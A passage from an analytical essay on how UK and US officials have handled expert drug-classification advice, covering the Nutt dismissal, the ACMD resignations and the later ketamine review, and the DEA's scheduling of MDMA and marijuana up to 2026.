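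In July Nutt gave a lecture at King's College London, which he had discussed with the Home Office beforehand. An edited version became public at the end of October, and newspapers covered it. *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (Corbyn, 2009) reports that he said smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness, and that those who wanted ecstasy in a lower class had "won the intellectual argument". He also criticised government policy for separating alcohol and tobacco from illegal drugs.

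Alan Johnson, who had replaced Smith as home secretary in June, dismissed Nutt on 30 October. Johnson wrote that he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy", had lost confidence in Nutt as an adviser, and wanted him to leave the council at once. *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* (Corbyn, 2009) quotes a letter to the *Guardian* in which Johnson said he respected Nutt's views but had dismissed him for campaigning against the government's policy while serving as its adviser.

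There is a stronger case for Johnson's position than the one he made. Ministers, unlike their advisers, answer to Parliament and the voters for the law on drugs. A chair who keeps arguing in public against a minister's decision does so with the authority of an official post, and a teenager or a parent may reasonably mistake the chair's views for government advice. Any scientist is free to attack drug policy, but the home secretary has no duty to provide an official post from which to do so. Ministers also need to talk frankly with their advisers, which is hard if they expect to read about disagreements in the newspapers. Nutt had already been reprimanded once that year. Sir Mark Walport, director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, defended Nutt but agreed that politicians ultimately decide whether to accept scientific advice. The Conservative opposition thought Johnson should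 have acted sooner.

Nutt accepted that advice and policy are different, but answered that they overlap, and that scientists can contribute little to policymaking if ministers bar them from that overlap. He saw it as his job to help the government and Parliament do the right thing about drugs and health, and to tell them when the council thought official statements about a drug's toxicity were misleading. He had published his views widely before the government made him chair. His strongest point was a question: if a home secretary can dismiss any member at will, "What kind of independence is that?"

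The Act gives Nutt some support. Parliament asked the council for opinions on policy as well as on toxicity, including whether to change the law and how to educate the public about the dangers of drugs. But the Act provides for the council to give those opinions to ministers, and it does not specify what a chair may say in a lecture. Nutt's remark about cannabis and psychosis was an assessment of harm, and his remark about ecstasy defended a recommendation that the council had published eight months earlier. The council had also studied young people's use of alcohol and tobacco, alongside illegal drugs, in a 2006 report. If all this counted as campaigning, a chair could hardly explain the council's own advice once a minister had rejected it.

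Johnson had a fair complaint about tone, since "won the intellectual argument" is how people talk about opponents, but dismissing Nutt was a poor remedy. It showed the remaining members that the person who rejected their advice could also remove them for defending it. It did not suppress any findings, because the council's reports on cannabis and ecstasy stayed in print, and a panel of experts convened by Nutt published its harm ranking the following year. Lord Drayson, the science minister in the same government, reportedly wrote to the prime minister's office that he was "appalled" by the dismissal.

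### The resignations

Two members resigned within days in protest at the dismissal: Les King, a chemist who had run the Drugs Intelligence Unit of the Forensic Science Service, and Marion Walker, who represented the Royal Pharmaceutical Society. Three more left over Nutt's treatment on 10 November, the day the council met Johnson: Simon Campbell, a chemist from the pharmaceutical industry; John Marsden, a research psychologist; and Ian Ragan, a scientific consultant.

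Two more members resigned in the spring of 2010. Polly Taylor, the council's veterinary member, left at the end of March because she no longer trusted the government to treat the council's advice properly. Eric Carlin, who worked in drug prevention, left a few days later over mephedrone, a then-legal stimulant that had drawn alarmed press coverage. The council had recommended on 29 March that mephedrone be made a Class B drug, and Johnson accepted the advice immediately. Carlin thought the council had yielded to pressure from politicians and the media without properly discussing how a ban would affect young people.

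Carlin's complaint is the more worrying kind for anyone designing such a body. The public can see when a minister rejects advice, but if experts hurry towards the answer a minister plainly wants, their advice matches the decision and the public has no reason to look further. Other members did not share Carlin's view of the mephedrone advice. The ACMD explained in its *Annual Report* for 2009–10 that it had reasoned by analogy with the amphetamines, which mephedrone resembles chemically and which were already in Class B.

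The report also describes some of the damage. The council called the events around the dismissal "destabilising". King had chaired its working group on new psychoactive substances, and the council's technical committee had to take over the group's work after he left. Another group, on people who take several drugs at once, suspended its outside work until it could find a new chair. Four of the members who left had held posts that the Act required the home secretary to fill. Omand counted seven resignations and said Nutt had resigned too, although the council called his departure a dismissal.

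### The promises of 2009 and 2010

Johnson and the remaining members met on 10 November 2009 and agreed a joint statement on academic freedom and the independence of scientific advice, which committed the government not to prejudge the council's advice. Johnson also promised that a home secretary inclined to reject advice would first meet the chair to discuss it and, if still unpersuaded, write to the whole council with reasons before commenting in public. The council and the Home Office put commitments like these into a working protocol, which they revised after the change of government in 2010.

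In March 2010 the government published general principles for all its scientific advisers, and the Ministerial Code, the rules of conduct for ministers, refers to them. Advisers may publish their research and discuss their advice publicly, even where it conflicts with policy, as long as they make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Ministers should not reject advice before it is published, and should publicly explain any decision that departs from it. Both sides also agree not to undermine mutual trust. Some scientists had objected to that clause when the government first drafted it, and with good reason. Johnson had dismissed Nutt because he had lost confidence in him, and a later home secretary could give the same reason and cite the clause in support.

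Omand supported the procedure and wanted it in the revised protocol. He thought ministers could legitimately disagree with the council on policy "even where there is no disputing the science", partly because they have to win votes in Parliament. But he thought it essential for public confidence that they warn the chair, give their reasons and allow a discussion. He also considered whether the council should separate its technical advice, on pharmacology for example, from its advice on prevention and policy, which would have addressed Johnson's worry about confusing the two. Everyone Omand consulted thought the mixture was a strength, because scientists could hear from teachers, doctors and police officers while they were still forming their conclusions.

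When the council gives scientific and policy advice together, a minister who disagrees with it over policing can appear to be disputing its pharmacology. The council's dislike of criminal penalties can also look like a finding about a drug. Omand accepted that the council's judgments involve values, and noted that the weights in its early work on multicriteria scoring would always be partly subjective.

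The Home Office had also helped earlier, after criticism from a parliamentary committee, by moving the council's secretariat from its drug policy unit to the office of its chief scientific adviser. The officials who drafted the minister's policy therefore no longer served the experts who reviewed it. But none of these measures changed the law on who appoints and dismisses members.

### The 2011 change to the law

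Parliament soon loosened the law on the council's membership, the opposite of what Nutt's supporters would have wanted. The Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011 removed the requirements to appoint someone from each of the six fields and to appoint people who knew the social problems of drug misuse. Since 15 November 2011, the only membership rules have been that the council must have at least 20 members and that the home secretary must consult whatever organisations seem appropriate before choosing them.

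The government argued that the change would make the council more flexible. In its drug strategy of December 2010, it praised the council's expertise and said the membership should be able to respond to a faster pace of events, chiefly the arrival of new synthetic drugs. This argument had some merit. The old list guaranteed a seat for a dentist but not for a toxicologist, which was not ideal for assessing synthetic drugs. Resignations had also caused legal trouble under the old rule, because the home secretary had to refill four required posts after the 2009 dispute. However, the rule had guaranteed a minimum of expertise whoever was in office. The UK Drug Policy Commission, an independent body that studied drug policy, asked the government to reconsider in December 2010. The council has kept a strongly scientific membership in practice, and in 2026 its chair was a clinical toxicologist,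 David Wood. This reflects the choices of successive home secretaries, since the law now allows them to appoint a council with no doctors or chemists.

The same Act created temporary class drug orders, under which the home secretary can ban an unclassified substance for up to a year while the council studies it. The ban lapses after 40 days unless both Houses approve it. Normally the home secretary must first consult the whole council. If the threat to public safety or health seems urgent, the home secretary need only consult the chair, or a member the chair has nominated, on whether to make the order. The power meets a real need, since the alarm over mephedrone had put the council under pressure to finish its work quickly. But in an emergency, the legal check can consist of one person, whom the home secretary chose and can remove.

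### Vetting in 2019

The next conflict was over appointments. Alex Stevens, a criminologist and member of the council, resigned in early October 2019, almost ten years after Nutt's dismissal. He explained why in *Ten years of 'independence' in drug policy advice*, published by the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies. By his account, ministers had blocked qualified candidates after vetting their Twitter posts for opinions on drugs, Brexit and the Windrush scandal (the Home Office's wrongful treatment of long-settled Caribbean migrants). Council members asked for information and assurances about the process, and ministers refused. Stevens concluded that ministers were choosing members who already agreed with them.

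Stevens distinguished this from rejecting advice, which he accepted ministers had a democratic and legal right to do. He resigned because he thought they had broken the working protocol. This is one participant's account, and he had a grievance. The Home Office was also entitled to check candidates for public posts, since an adviser's public statements can affect whether people trust the advice. But a minister cannot judge a candidate's knowledge of opioid treatment from their view on Brexit. If ministers had a defensible test, they could have published it. Home Office ministers made these decisions without giving the council or the public their reasons.

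Vetting also attracts less attention than dismissal. Johnson had to write a letter, defend it in the press and face a revolt, while a minister who rejects a candidate usually has to do none of these things. The council then advises in good faith, but readers of its advice cannot see what the rejected candidates might have argued. The protocol covered how advice was treated after experts gave it, and offered little protection when members were being appointed.

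Stevens also thought that Nutt's dismissal had made the council cautious. In the decade since, it had seldom commented on the overall legal framework for drugs, although the Act entitles it to, "perhaps for fear of being seen to be 'campaigning'". Stevens had served on the council, but this was his guess about its motives. The council was still willing to speak out on some matters, and in 2016 it called for continued spending on opioid substitution treatment. The government formally accepted this recommendation while, by Stevens's account, overseeing large cuts to the budget for drug treatment. Because it had not rejected the advice, it did not have to give written reasons.

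### Khat and nitrous oxide

Khat, a stimulant leaf, came last in Nutt's 2007 ranking. The council advised against banning it in 2005 and again in January 2013, after ministers asked for a second review. In July 2013 Theresa May, the home secretary, announced that khat would go into Class C, and the ban took effect in June 2014. In a statement to Parliament, she explained that other European countries had banned khat and that she feared Britain would become a base for smuggling it to them. The council assesses harm within the United Kingdom, so it was not well placed to judge that risk. The case is a fairly clean example of a minister adding a consideration that the experts had not been asked to settle.

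Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, is a medical anaesthetic and a propellant for whipped cream. Young people also inhale it from balloons, and heavy use can damage the nerves. In September 2021 the home secretary, Priti Patel, asked the council to review it. On 6 March 2023 the council advised against bringing it under the 1971 Act, because the penalties would be out of proportion to the harm and the controls would burden hospitals and caterers. Selling the gas for its effects was already an offence under a 2016 law, and the council preferred better enforcement of that law.

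The government, with Suella Braverman as home secretary, announced a ban before the end of the month. It presented the ban as part of a plan against antisocial behaviour, and cited litter, the worry caused by groups using the gas in parks, and the danger to young people's health. Parliament approved the order, and nitrous oxide entered Class C on 8 November 2023. The main change was that possessing the gas for its effects became a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

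Ministers gave public reasons for controlling nitrous oxide, and disorder in parks is a harm on which voters may disagree with scientists. The council had considered social as well as medical harms and found them too slight to justify the controls, so the two sides disagreed about how much weight to give evidence both had seen. *Where next for UK ketamine policy and law*, published by Transform, which campaigns for the legal regulation of drugs, groups nitrous oxide with cannabis as cases where the government made its preferred result clear before the council reported. Patel had said in 2021 that she was ready to take tough action, but she had also tied it to the experts' advice. Brown's remarks on cannabis are a better example of a decision taken in advance. In both cases the government had the council's full report when it formally decided, and had read at least enough of it to know that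 it disagreed.

### Ketamine

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that some people take for the feeling of detachment it produces. Frequent heavy use can destroy the bladder. Ketamine entered Class C in 2006 and moved to Class B in 2014, on the council's advice. In January 2025, after a coroner had called for action over a man's death, the policing minister, Diana Johnson, asked the council for a new assessment, and in particular whether ketamine should move to Class A (Home Office, 2025).

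Transform regards this as another sign of the result ministers wanted. A question that names one option does lean towards it, but the minister made no announcement. Nine days before the report came out, the Home Office promised only to consider the recommendations carefully, in an answer recorded in the UK Parliament's *Ketamine* (2026). Compared with 2008, when the prime minister argued for one outcome on television, ministers largely kept their promise not to prejudge.

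The ACMD's *Ketamine* (2026), published on 28 January, advised keeping the drug in Class B, and it contains evidence for and against that advice. The number of people aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales who had used ketamine in the past year rose from 160,000 in 2014–15 to 299,000 in 2022–23, then fell to 264,000 in 2024–25. Over those ten years the number seeking treatment rose twelvefold. Ketamine appeared on 60 death certificates in 2024, up from 14 in 2017, but cocaine appeared on 1,279. In a separate database of coroners' cases, ketamine helped to cause 60% of the deaths in which it was found in the body in 2014, and 43% in 2024.

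The members disagreed over what should determine a drug's class. They all accepted that ketamine's acute harms, such as poisonings and deaths, fitted Class B. Some thought that the spread of heavy use, and of the permanent damage it causes, now justified Class A. Others replied that the council had already known in 2013 how severe the damage was, and warned against reclassifying a drug because more people were taking it if the harm to each user had not changed. This is close to the dispute between Caulkins and Nutt over counting users. The council's operating procedure does not settle it, because it typically reserves Class A for substances with the greatest risk of harm "to the user and/or wider society", and the number of users affects the harm to society but not the harm to each user.

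Police bodies and the members with police backgrounds mostly favoured Class A, which they thought could attract more resources and deter some sellers. Most bereaved or affected families who sent in evidence agreed. Most health and social care professionals opposed it, fearing that users would be less willing to seek help, that young people would get criminal records, and that research into ketamine as a treatment for depression would suffer. The council admitted that there was little evidence for or against any of these effects. Police officers have no roadside or street test for ketamine powder, so a higher class might not lead to more arrests. The Home Office could not offer better evidence because it had never assessed the effects of the 2014 move to Class B, as a minister confirmed in a parliamentary answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Ketamine* (2025).

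A majority of the council judged that the disadvantages of Class A outweighed the possible benefits, but the report states that this was "by no means a unanimous recommendation". Members agreed much more widely that a change of class alone would make little difference. Unlike the 2007 and 2010 rankings, the report gives the arguments on both sides fully enough for a minister to adopt the minority's view and explain why. The passage recording the recommendation does not count the votes or name the dissenters.

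A spokesman for the elected police and crime commissioners said that the decision not to move ketamine to Class A "fails to reflect the clear and escalating harm" (Jacques, 2026, *APCC 'disappointed' at failure to reclassify ketamine as Class A drug*). Drug Science, the successor to the committee that Nutt founded after his dismissal, welcomed the advice, which Barnett described as broadly in line with Drug Science's own submission (*Drug Science Responds to the ACMD's Review of Ketamine Use and Harms*).

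The government neither accepted nor rejected the advice in the months that followed. On 18 May 2026 the policing minister, Sarah Jones, told an MP that ministers would respond "as soon as possible", as Parallel Parliament's *Ketamine* (2026) records. Asked three days later in the same inquiry how the council had reached its conclusion, she answered that the council was independent and that its decision-making was a matter for the council. In September she sent the council a long-delayed reply to a different report, on synthetic drugs, in which she quoted and answered each recommendation.

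Some delay in the government's reply to the ketamine report is understandable, because several departments have to contribute and many of the report's 15 recommendations concern health services and schools. But the procedure agreed after Nutt's dismissal starts only when a home secretary is inclined to reject advice. While ministers are still considering the report, ketamine stays in Class B, as the council recommended, and ministers do not have to give anyone an explanation. The council's other proposals, for treatment, training and a usable police test, are also on hold. The government accepted every recommendation in the council's 2013 ketamine report, but the council wrote in 2026 that it could not tell how many had been carried out.

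## MDMA and marijuana in the United States, 1984 to 2016: the judge recommends, the agency refuses

American law gives scientists more power on paper than British law, which lets the home secretary reject any advice about a drug's class. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the health department's findings on scientific and medical matters bind the official who places a drug in a schedule, or tier. Even so, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department, put MDMA in the strictest schedule in the 1980s and kept marijuana there through 2016. In both cases it overruled an administrative law judge, an official who hears evidence within an agency and recommends a decision to its head.

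### How the Act divides the work

Officials assign a drug to one of the Act's five schedules based mainly on how likely people are to abuse it and whether it has a "currently accepted medical use". They also consider how safe it is under medical supervision and how strong a dependence it causes.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | high | none | heroin, LSD, psilocybin |
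| II | high | yes, perhaps with severe restrictions | cocaine, fentanyl, oxycodone |
| III | lower than I and II | yes | ketamine, anabolic steroids |
| IV | lower than III | yes | Valium, Xanax |
| V | lower than IV | yes | cough syrups with a little codeine |

This order does not closely match harm. Cocaine is one schedule less strict than LSD because doctors use it as a local anaesthetic, although Nutt's 2010 panel gave it nearly four times LSD's harm score. The table also has no row for a drug with moderate potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The DEA has treated Schedule I as the only place for any drug of abuse without an accepted medical use.

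Before controlling a drug, officials must consider eight factors:

1. its actual or relative potential for abuse
2. the scientific evidence of its pharmacological effect
3. the state of scientific knowledge about it
4. how people have abused it in the past and abuse it now
5. how widespread, long-lasting and serious that abuse is
6. any risk to public health
7. how strongly it produces dependence
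8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already under control

The Act attaches no scores or weights to these factors, so two officials can work through the same list and reach opposite conclusions.

The attorney general has the power to schedule drugs and has delegated it to the DEA since 1973. The DEA gathers data and asks the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation. If the department advises against controlling the drug at all, the DEA may not control it. Otherwise the DEA publishes a proposed rule, and anyone with an interest can request a hearing before an administrative law judge. The DEA's administrator then makes the final decision, which opponents can challenge in a federal appeals court.

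*Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* (Marks, 2025, Yale Law Journal Forum) traces this arrangement to a dispute in Congress. The Nixon administration's first draft of the bill required the attorney general only to ask for medical advice before scheduling a drug. Doctors and researchers objected, and the House rewrote the bill. Congressman Paul Rogers told the House that scientific and medical decisions were "not in the competency" of the Justice Department.

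The health department has sometimes used its veto. In 2002 the DEA temporarily put TFMPP, a synthetic drug that sellers promoted as ecstasy, in Schedule I. When the DEA tried to make the listing permanent, the department advised against any control, and TFMPP came off the schedules. In 2018 the department blocked a DEA plan to ban the active ingredients of kratom, a Southeast Asian leaf that many Americans take in place of opioids. A senior health official argued that a ban could drive some users to heroin or fentanyl.

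### MDMA

MDMA was legal in 1984, and a few American psychiatrists gave it to patients during psychotherapy. That January the DEA analysed the drug under the eight factors and concluded that it belonged in Schedule I. In March it sent the analysis to the health department. An official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the part of the department that approves medicines, searched the FDA's files and found no mention of MDMA. The department corrected some typographical errors and agreed with the DEA. It consulted neither outside doctors nor the FDA's panel of experts on drug abuse. The National Institute on Drug Abuse, a federal research institute, had written that the DEA's evidence did not show a potential for abuse in animals, but FDA staff did not forward the letter to the senior officials who signed the recommendation.

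Several doctors obtained a hearing, among them Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard psychiatrist who wanted to study MDMA as a treatment. On 1 July 1985, while the hearing was still under way, the DEA's head, John Lawn, put the drug in Schedule I under an emergency power that Congress had created the year before. Two appeals courts later held this placement invalid because the attorney general had never formally delegated the power to the DEA, according to *United States v. Franz* (Middle District of Florida, 1993).

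The administrative law judge, Francis Young, heard 33 witnesses. In May 1986 he found that MDMA met none of the three conditions for Schedule I and recommended Schedule III. He judged whether the drug had an accepted medical use by looking at what doctors did in practice. He borrowed a standard from malpractice law, under which a treatment is acceptable if a "respectable minority" of physicians recognise it.

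Two DEA lawyers, Stone and Johnson, replied in *Government's Exceptions to the Opinion and Recommended Ruling* that "accepted" must mean approved by the FDA for sale. The clinical evidence was thin. One psychiatrist had written up his own observations of 29 people, five of whom took MDMA to become more creative. In another study, 21 people brought their own MDMA, which nobody tested, so the doctors did not know what dose anyone took. The lawyers warned that under Young's standard, a handful of the 600,000 practitioners registered with the DEA could make a new compound, take it, give it to people who enjoyed it, and keep it out of Schedule I by declaring it useful.

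They also accused Young of bias. Lawn removed that accusation from the record at the petitioners' request, according to *Introduction to the Legal Records of the DEA Administrative Law Judge Hearings*, a history by the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), which campaigns for the medical use of MDMA. But he adopted his lawyers' definition, and MDMA went into Schedule I in November 1986.

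Grinspoon appealed, and in September 1987 he won on the definition. Judge Coffin (1987), in *Grinspoon v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, explained that the FDA can refuse approval for reasons unrelated to whether a drug works, such as missing patent information. Nobody could patent MDMA, so nobody had a commercial reason to seek approval for it. If the lack of approval settled the question, the hearing that Congress required would be a formality.

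The court did not adopt Young's standard, however. It left the DEA to write a new definition, and it upheld the finding that MDMA had a high potential for abuse. The DEA had based that finding mainly on MDMA's resemblance to other drugs. MDMA is chemically close to MDA, which was already in Schedule I, and rats trained to recognise MDA or amphetamine also recognised MDMA. Grinspoon answered that MDMA made up only about one in 10,000 of the DEA's drug exhibits, and that resemblance was a poor guide, since a World Health Organization committee had examined 17 uncontrolled drugs from the same chemical family and recommended controlling only nine. He was asking the DEA to grade risk rather than hazard. The court sided with the DEA because the Act refers to "potential" abuse, and because judges should not choose between two sets of respectable scientific evidence. It acknowledged that it might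 have preferred Grinspoon's approach if the decision had been its own.

The court also found that the health department had "simply rubber-stamped" the DEA's analysis, but held that this did no legal harm because the DEA had enough evidence of its own. The ruling left the Act's main scientific safeguard weak, because the DEA had to ask for an independent evaluation but its decision could survive without one.

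Lawn returned MDMA to Schedule I in February 1988. His new definition of accepted medical use had eight criteria, including clinical trials in humans, general availability of the drug, and use by a substantial part of the medical profession. These criteria were separate from the Act's eight factors.

### Marijuana

The National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) had petitioned to remove marijuana from Schedule I in May 1972, about a year after the Act took effect. Young (1988) recounts the history of the case in *Marijuana Rescheduling Petition*. The DEA's predecessor refused even to accept the petition, saying that a 1961 treaty left it no choice. An appeals court sent the case back in 1974. After a three-day hearing, another administrative law judge agreed with NORML on several issues, but the DEA denied the petition "in all respects", and the court sent it back again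 in 1977. In June 1979 the health department recommended keeping marijuana in Schedule I, and the DEA denied the petition ten days later without another hearing. The court returned the case a third time in 1980, and Young began work on it in 1986.

In early 1987 NORML narrowed its request to Schedule II, and all the parties agreed, for the purposes of the case, that marijuana had a high potential for abuse. The remaining questions were medical use and safety. Young found that many doctors accepted smoked marijuana as a treatment for the severe nausea and vomiting caused by chemotherapy. At the University of California in San Francisco, nearly every young chemotherapy patient was using it by 1976. A Kansas City doctor estimated that about 5% of his cancer patients had used it over 15 years. Young called the facts about chemotherapy uncontroverted. He rejected the claim for glaucoma, an eye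 disease, because he found too little evidence that a respectable minority of doctors accepted marijuana as a treatment for it. In September 1988 he recommended Schedule II.

Lawn refused in December 1989. He required clinical trials, while Young had counted doctors' acceptance, so the two could have agreed on everything that happened in San Francisco's cancer wards and still reached opposite results. In both cases, the finding of "no currently accepted medical use" depended mostly on an official's legal choice about how to define those words, which a reader who saw only the conclusion would not know.

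In *ACT v. DEA*, Silberman (1991) held that the DEA administrator could reject the "respectable minority" standard. But the court sent the case back because a Schedule I drug could never meet some of the eight criteria. For example, it could not become generally available to doctors, who cannot lawfully prescribe it.

The next administrator, Robert Bonner, reduced the criteria to five in March 1992. A drug needed known and reproducible chemistry, adequate safety studies, well-controlled studies proving that it worked, acceptance by qualified experts, and widely available scientific evidence. Bonner denied the petition again, and dismissed patients' accounts because "sick people are not objective scientific observers" of their own health. The appeals court upheld his decision in 1994, 22 years after NORML first petitioned. In a different marijuana case in 2013, the same court accepted that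 the DEA could require studies comparable to those the FDA requires for approval. The 1987 ruling still barred the DEA from treating the lack of FDA approval as conclusive, but a drug now needed much the same evidence as it would for approval.

In August 2016 the DEA denied two more petitions, one filed by the governors of Rhode Island and Washington State in 2011 and the other by a nurse practitioner in New Mexico. By then 25 states had legalised medical marijuana. This time no judge heard the evidence, and the health department recommended Schedule I after applying the five-part test. *Marijuana and the Tyrannies of Scheduling* (Mikos, 2024) describes how the department dropped that test in its next review, in 2023. The DEA's acting head, Chuck Rosenberg, told National Public Radio that the decision depended on whether marijuana was a safe and effective medicine, not on how dangerous it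 was. He described the Act accurately, and under it a drug can stay in the strictest tier because nobody has proved that it works as a treatment.

### Why few drugs leave Schedule I

Researchers need FDA approval and a special DEA registration to study a Schedule I drug, and must follow stricter security and reporting rules than for drugs in other schedules. Grinspoon told the court that Schedule I status also deters volunteers and makes university review boards reluctant. The five-part test then required the large controlled studies that these burdens make slow and expensive. In 1987 the court did not doubt that the burdens were real, but ruled that the DEA did not have to consider them because Congress had already accepted them.

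Marijuana researchers also had only one legal supplier, a government-funded farm at the University of Mississippi. Lyle Craker, an agronomist in Massachusetts, applied to grow more. An administrative law judge recommended in 2007 that the DEA let him, but the DEA refused in 2009. Drug Policy Alliance and MAPS, two groups that oppose the DEA's policies, studied five cases in a joint report and list this as one of three in which administrators overruled their judges.

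Marks counted scheduling actions through the end of 2024. Officials added uncontrolled substances to the schedules 487 times and removed drugs only 19 times. They moved drugs to a stricter schedule 16 times and to a looser one 10 times. Drugs left Schedule I only 10 times. Marks attributes much of this imbalance to a double standard for evidence. The DEA has cited anecdotes from the internet when proposing to add a drug, but it rejects patients' anecdotes as unreliable when asked to move a drug to a looser schedule.

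Part of that double standard is reasonable. A few reports of poisoning can justify caution about a new substance, but a few reports of recovery cannot show that a treatment works, because some patients would have improved anyway. The problem is that an ordinary placement in Schedule I lasts until someone produces the evidence to end it, whereas Britain's temporary class drug orders lapse within a year.

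The counts do not measure how much of the delay scheduling caused. Many of the additions were synthetic street drugs that nobody was developing as medicines. Marks reports that research on MDMA stopped for about twenty years after its placement in Schedule I and that late-stage trials did not begin until 2019, but the drug also had no patent to attract a company. Synthetic THC, marijuana's main active ingredient, did have a company developing it. The FDA approved it in capsule form in 1985, and the DEA moved the capsules to Schedule II the following year. Schedule I was therefore hardest to leave for drugs that no company wanted to develop.

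### Who should have decided

Marks argues that the courts and both departments have misread the Act. He reads it as giving the health department sole authority over scientific questions, including a drug's potential for abuse and its medical use, and leaving the DEA law enforcement questions, such as how much abuse was actually taking place. The department's findings should therefore bind the DEA until the final decision and prevent it from moving a drug into a stricter schedule than the science supports. Marks cites the 1970 debates and a 1980 article in which the head of the FDA's drug abuse staff wrote that the DEA would not choose a stricter schedule than the department recommended. He also cites *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), in which the Supreme Court stopped the attorney general from using the Act against doctors who prescribed drugs for assisted suicide. The court concluded that Congress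 had not meant to leave medical judgments to an official without medical expertise. The Regulatory Review's *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (2026) notes that Marks also wants Congress to amend the Act to make the division clear.

Coffin's court read the same words more narrowly, holding that the department's findings bind the DEA on scientific and medical matters but not on which schedule to choose. Those findings still limit the choice, because a drug with an accepted medical use cannot be placed in Schedule I. Whoever defines "accepted medical use" therefore largely decides the schedule, and for most of this period that was the DEA. Kreit (2026), in the Wake Forest Law Review, argues that overlooked evidence from the history of the drug laws undermines the DEA's definition.

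Marks makes a good case that Congress wanted scientists to settle scientific questions, but his reading of the Act might not have changed the results. The health department recommended Schedule I for MDMA in 1984 and for marijuana in 1979 and again before the 2016 denials. If those recommendations had bound the DEA, Young's hearings could not have put either drug in a lower schedule. Marks replies, in effect, that the 1984 document was not a real evaluation and so could not bind anyone. His safeguard would have required a health department willing to do its own evaluations, which no wording in the Act could guarantee.

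The DEA also had a better argument on the evidence than its critics usually admit. Stone and Johnson quoted a 1973 Supreme Court opinion warning that physicians' beliefs about a drug, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". Young's standard would have let a small group of enthusiasts decide a legal question, and a company selling the drug could have paid them to do it. In 2024, after MDMA had been tested in trials, the FDA refused to approve it and asked for another trial. The DEA openly overrode Young's recommendations, publishing its reasons and defending them in court, so anyone can compare his findings with Lawn's answers. The handling of MDMA in 1984 is more troubling, because the supposedly independent assessment was the DEA's own.

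But the argument supports only the conclusion that MDMA and marijuana were unproven medicines, which is no reason to control them as strictly as heroin. That is mainly the fault of the Act, which has no milder schedule for an unproven medicine. According to the news site Marijuana Moment, the legal scholars Matthew Lawrence and David Pozen add in a *Science* paper that the Act lets officials count only medical benefits, not recreational or religious uses or the gain from imprisoning fewer people. They conclude that the DEA could not reach a sensible result for a drug as popular as marijuana, however wisely it applied the law.

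## Marijuana from 2022 to 2026: reclassification ordered from the top

For fifty years petitioners asked the government to move marijuana out of Schedule I, and the DEA refused. President Joe Biden, a Democrat, asked for a review in October 2022, and President Donald Trump, a Republican, told officials in December 2025 to finish moving the drug to Schedule III. The Justice Department moved medical marijuana to Schedule III in April 2026 without waiting for a hearing. Other marijuana was still in Schedule I in early December 2026, and news outlets had not yet reported a recommendation from the judge who heard the case.

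In Britain's disputes over cannabis, ecstasy and khat, politicians wanted a stricter tier than their experts did. In the American marijuana case, Presidents Biden and Trump both wanted a looser tier and the health department recommended one, but a DEA scientist gave evidence that helped opponents of the change.

### A new test of medical use

Biden's request went to the health department and the DEA, according to the Drug Enforcement and Policy Center's *Timeline of Federal Marijuana Rescheduling 2022-2026* (2026). He did not name a schedule, but officials could easily tell which answer he would like, because he pointed out that the law put marijuana in the same tier as heroin and in a stricter tier than fentanyl.

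On 29 August 2023 the health department recommended Schedule III. It had replaced the five-part test of accepted medical use that it applied before the 2016 refusal with a two-part test. The new test required that licensed practitioners have widespread current experience of using the drug medically, under state programmes that medical regulators recognise, and that some credible scientific evidence support at least one of those uses. Like the standard that Judge Young applied in 1988, it starts from what doctors do, but it is harder to pass, because the "respectable minority" of doctors in Young's standard need not amount to widespread experience.

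A drug with an accepted medical use cannot stay in Schedule I, but it can go into Schedule II, so the health department also had to judge how likely people are to abuse marijuana. The Justice Department summarised the evidence on abuse in its April 2026 order, which Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana later attached to their lawsuit, *Petition for Review* (2026). The health department compared marijuana with drugs from Schedules I to IV on calls to poison centres, emergency visits, overdose deaths and similar measures. Marijuana ranked among the lowest on many of them, including several adjusted for how many people use each drug. Heroin, cocaine and oxycodone typically ranked near the top. Withdrawal from marijuana was milder than withdrawal from alcohol and about as bad as withdrawal from tobacco. However, 30% of people who reported nonmedical use of marijuana took it on 20 or more days a month.

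The department admitted that the order of the drugs on these measures did not consistently match their schedules, partly because different people use different drugs, so it judged the evidence as a whole. Unlike Nutt's panel, it published no weights or total score, so readers can check each figure but cannot use them to recalculate the conclusion.

In April 2024 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind federal agencies, concluded that passing the two-part test is enough to establish an accepted medical use. This definition, set by government lawyers, favoured a lower tier for marijuana, whereas an earlier one set by the DEA's administrators had favoured a higher tier. The Justice Department published a proposed rule on 21 May 2024 and received more than 42,000 comments.

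### The first hearing

More than 160 people and organisations asked to take part in the hearing on the proposal. According to DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), Anne Milgram, the agency's administrator at the time, chose 25. She turned down the governors of Colorado and New York, whose states license marijuana businesses. The Marijuana Herald's *Doctors and Researchers File Court Petition Challenging DEA's Marijuana Rescheduling Process* (2025) reports that a doctors' group she had also rejected went to court, arguing that the DEA had given no reasons for its choices and that no court could therefore tell whether its criteria were lawful. The administrative law judge, John Mulrooney, then checked whether the 25 had legal standing and ruled that some of them could not continue independently.

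The DEA was formally the proponent of the rule, so its lawyers had to argue for a change that the agency had resisted since 1972. Two participants who supported the change, Hemp for Victory and Village Farms International, asked Mulrooney to remove the DEA from that role, alleging that some of its officials had collaborated with witnesses who opposed it, according to The Marijuana Herald's *DEA Judge Urges Broader Participation in Marijuana Rescheduling Appeal Process* (2025). Mulrooney refused twice, but he also accused the government of deliberate disobedience for submitting the public comments on a compact disc after he had ordered paper copies.

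On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office, Mulrooney allowed the two participants to appeal to the DEA's administrator, cancelled the testimony due to start on 21 January, and suspended the case. The DEA then had to set a timetable for written arguments, but it never did. Trump's DEA administrator, Terrance Cole, had told senators that the proposal would be among his first priorities, but about a year after the suspension the parties were still reporting that "No briefing schedule has been set", according to Marijuana Moment.

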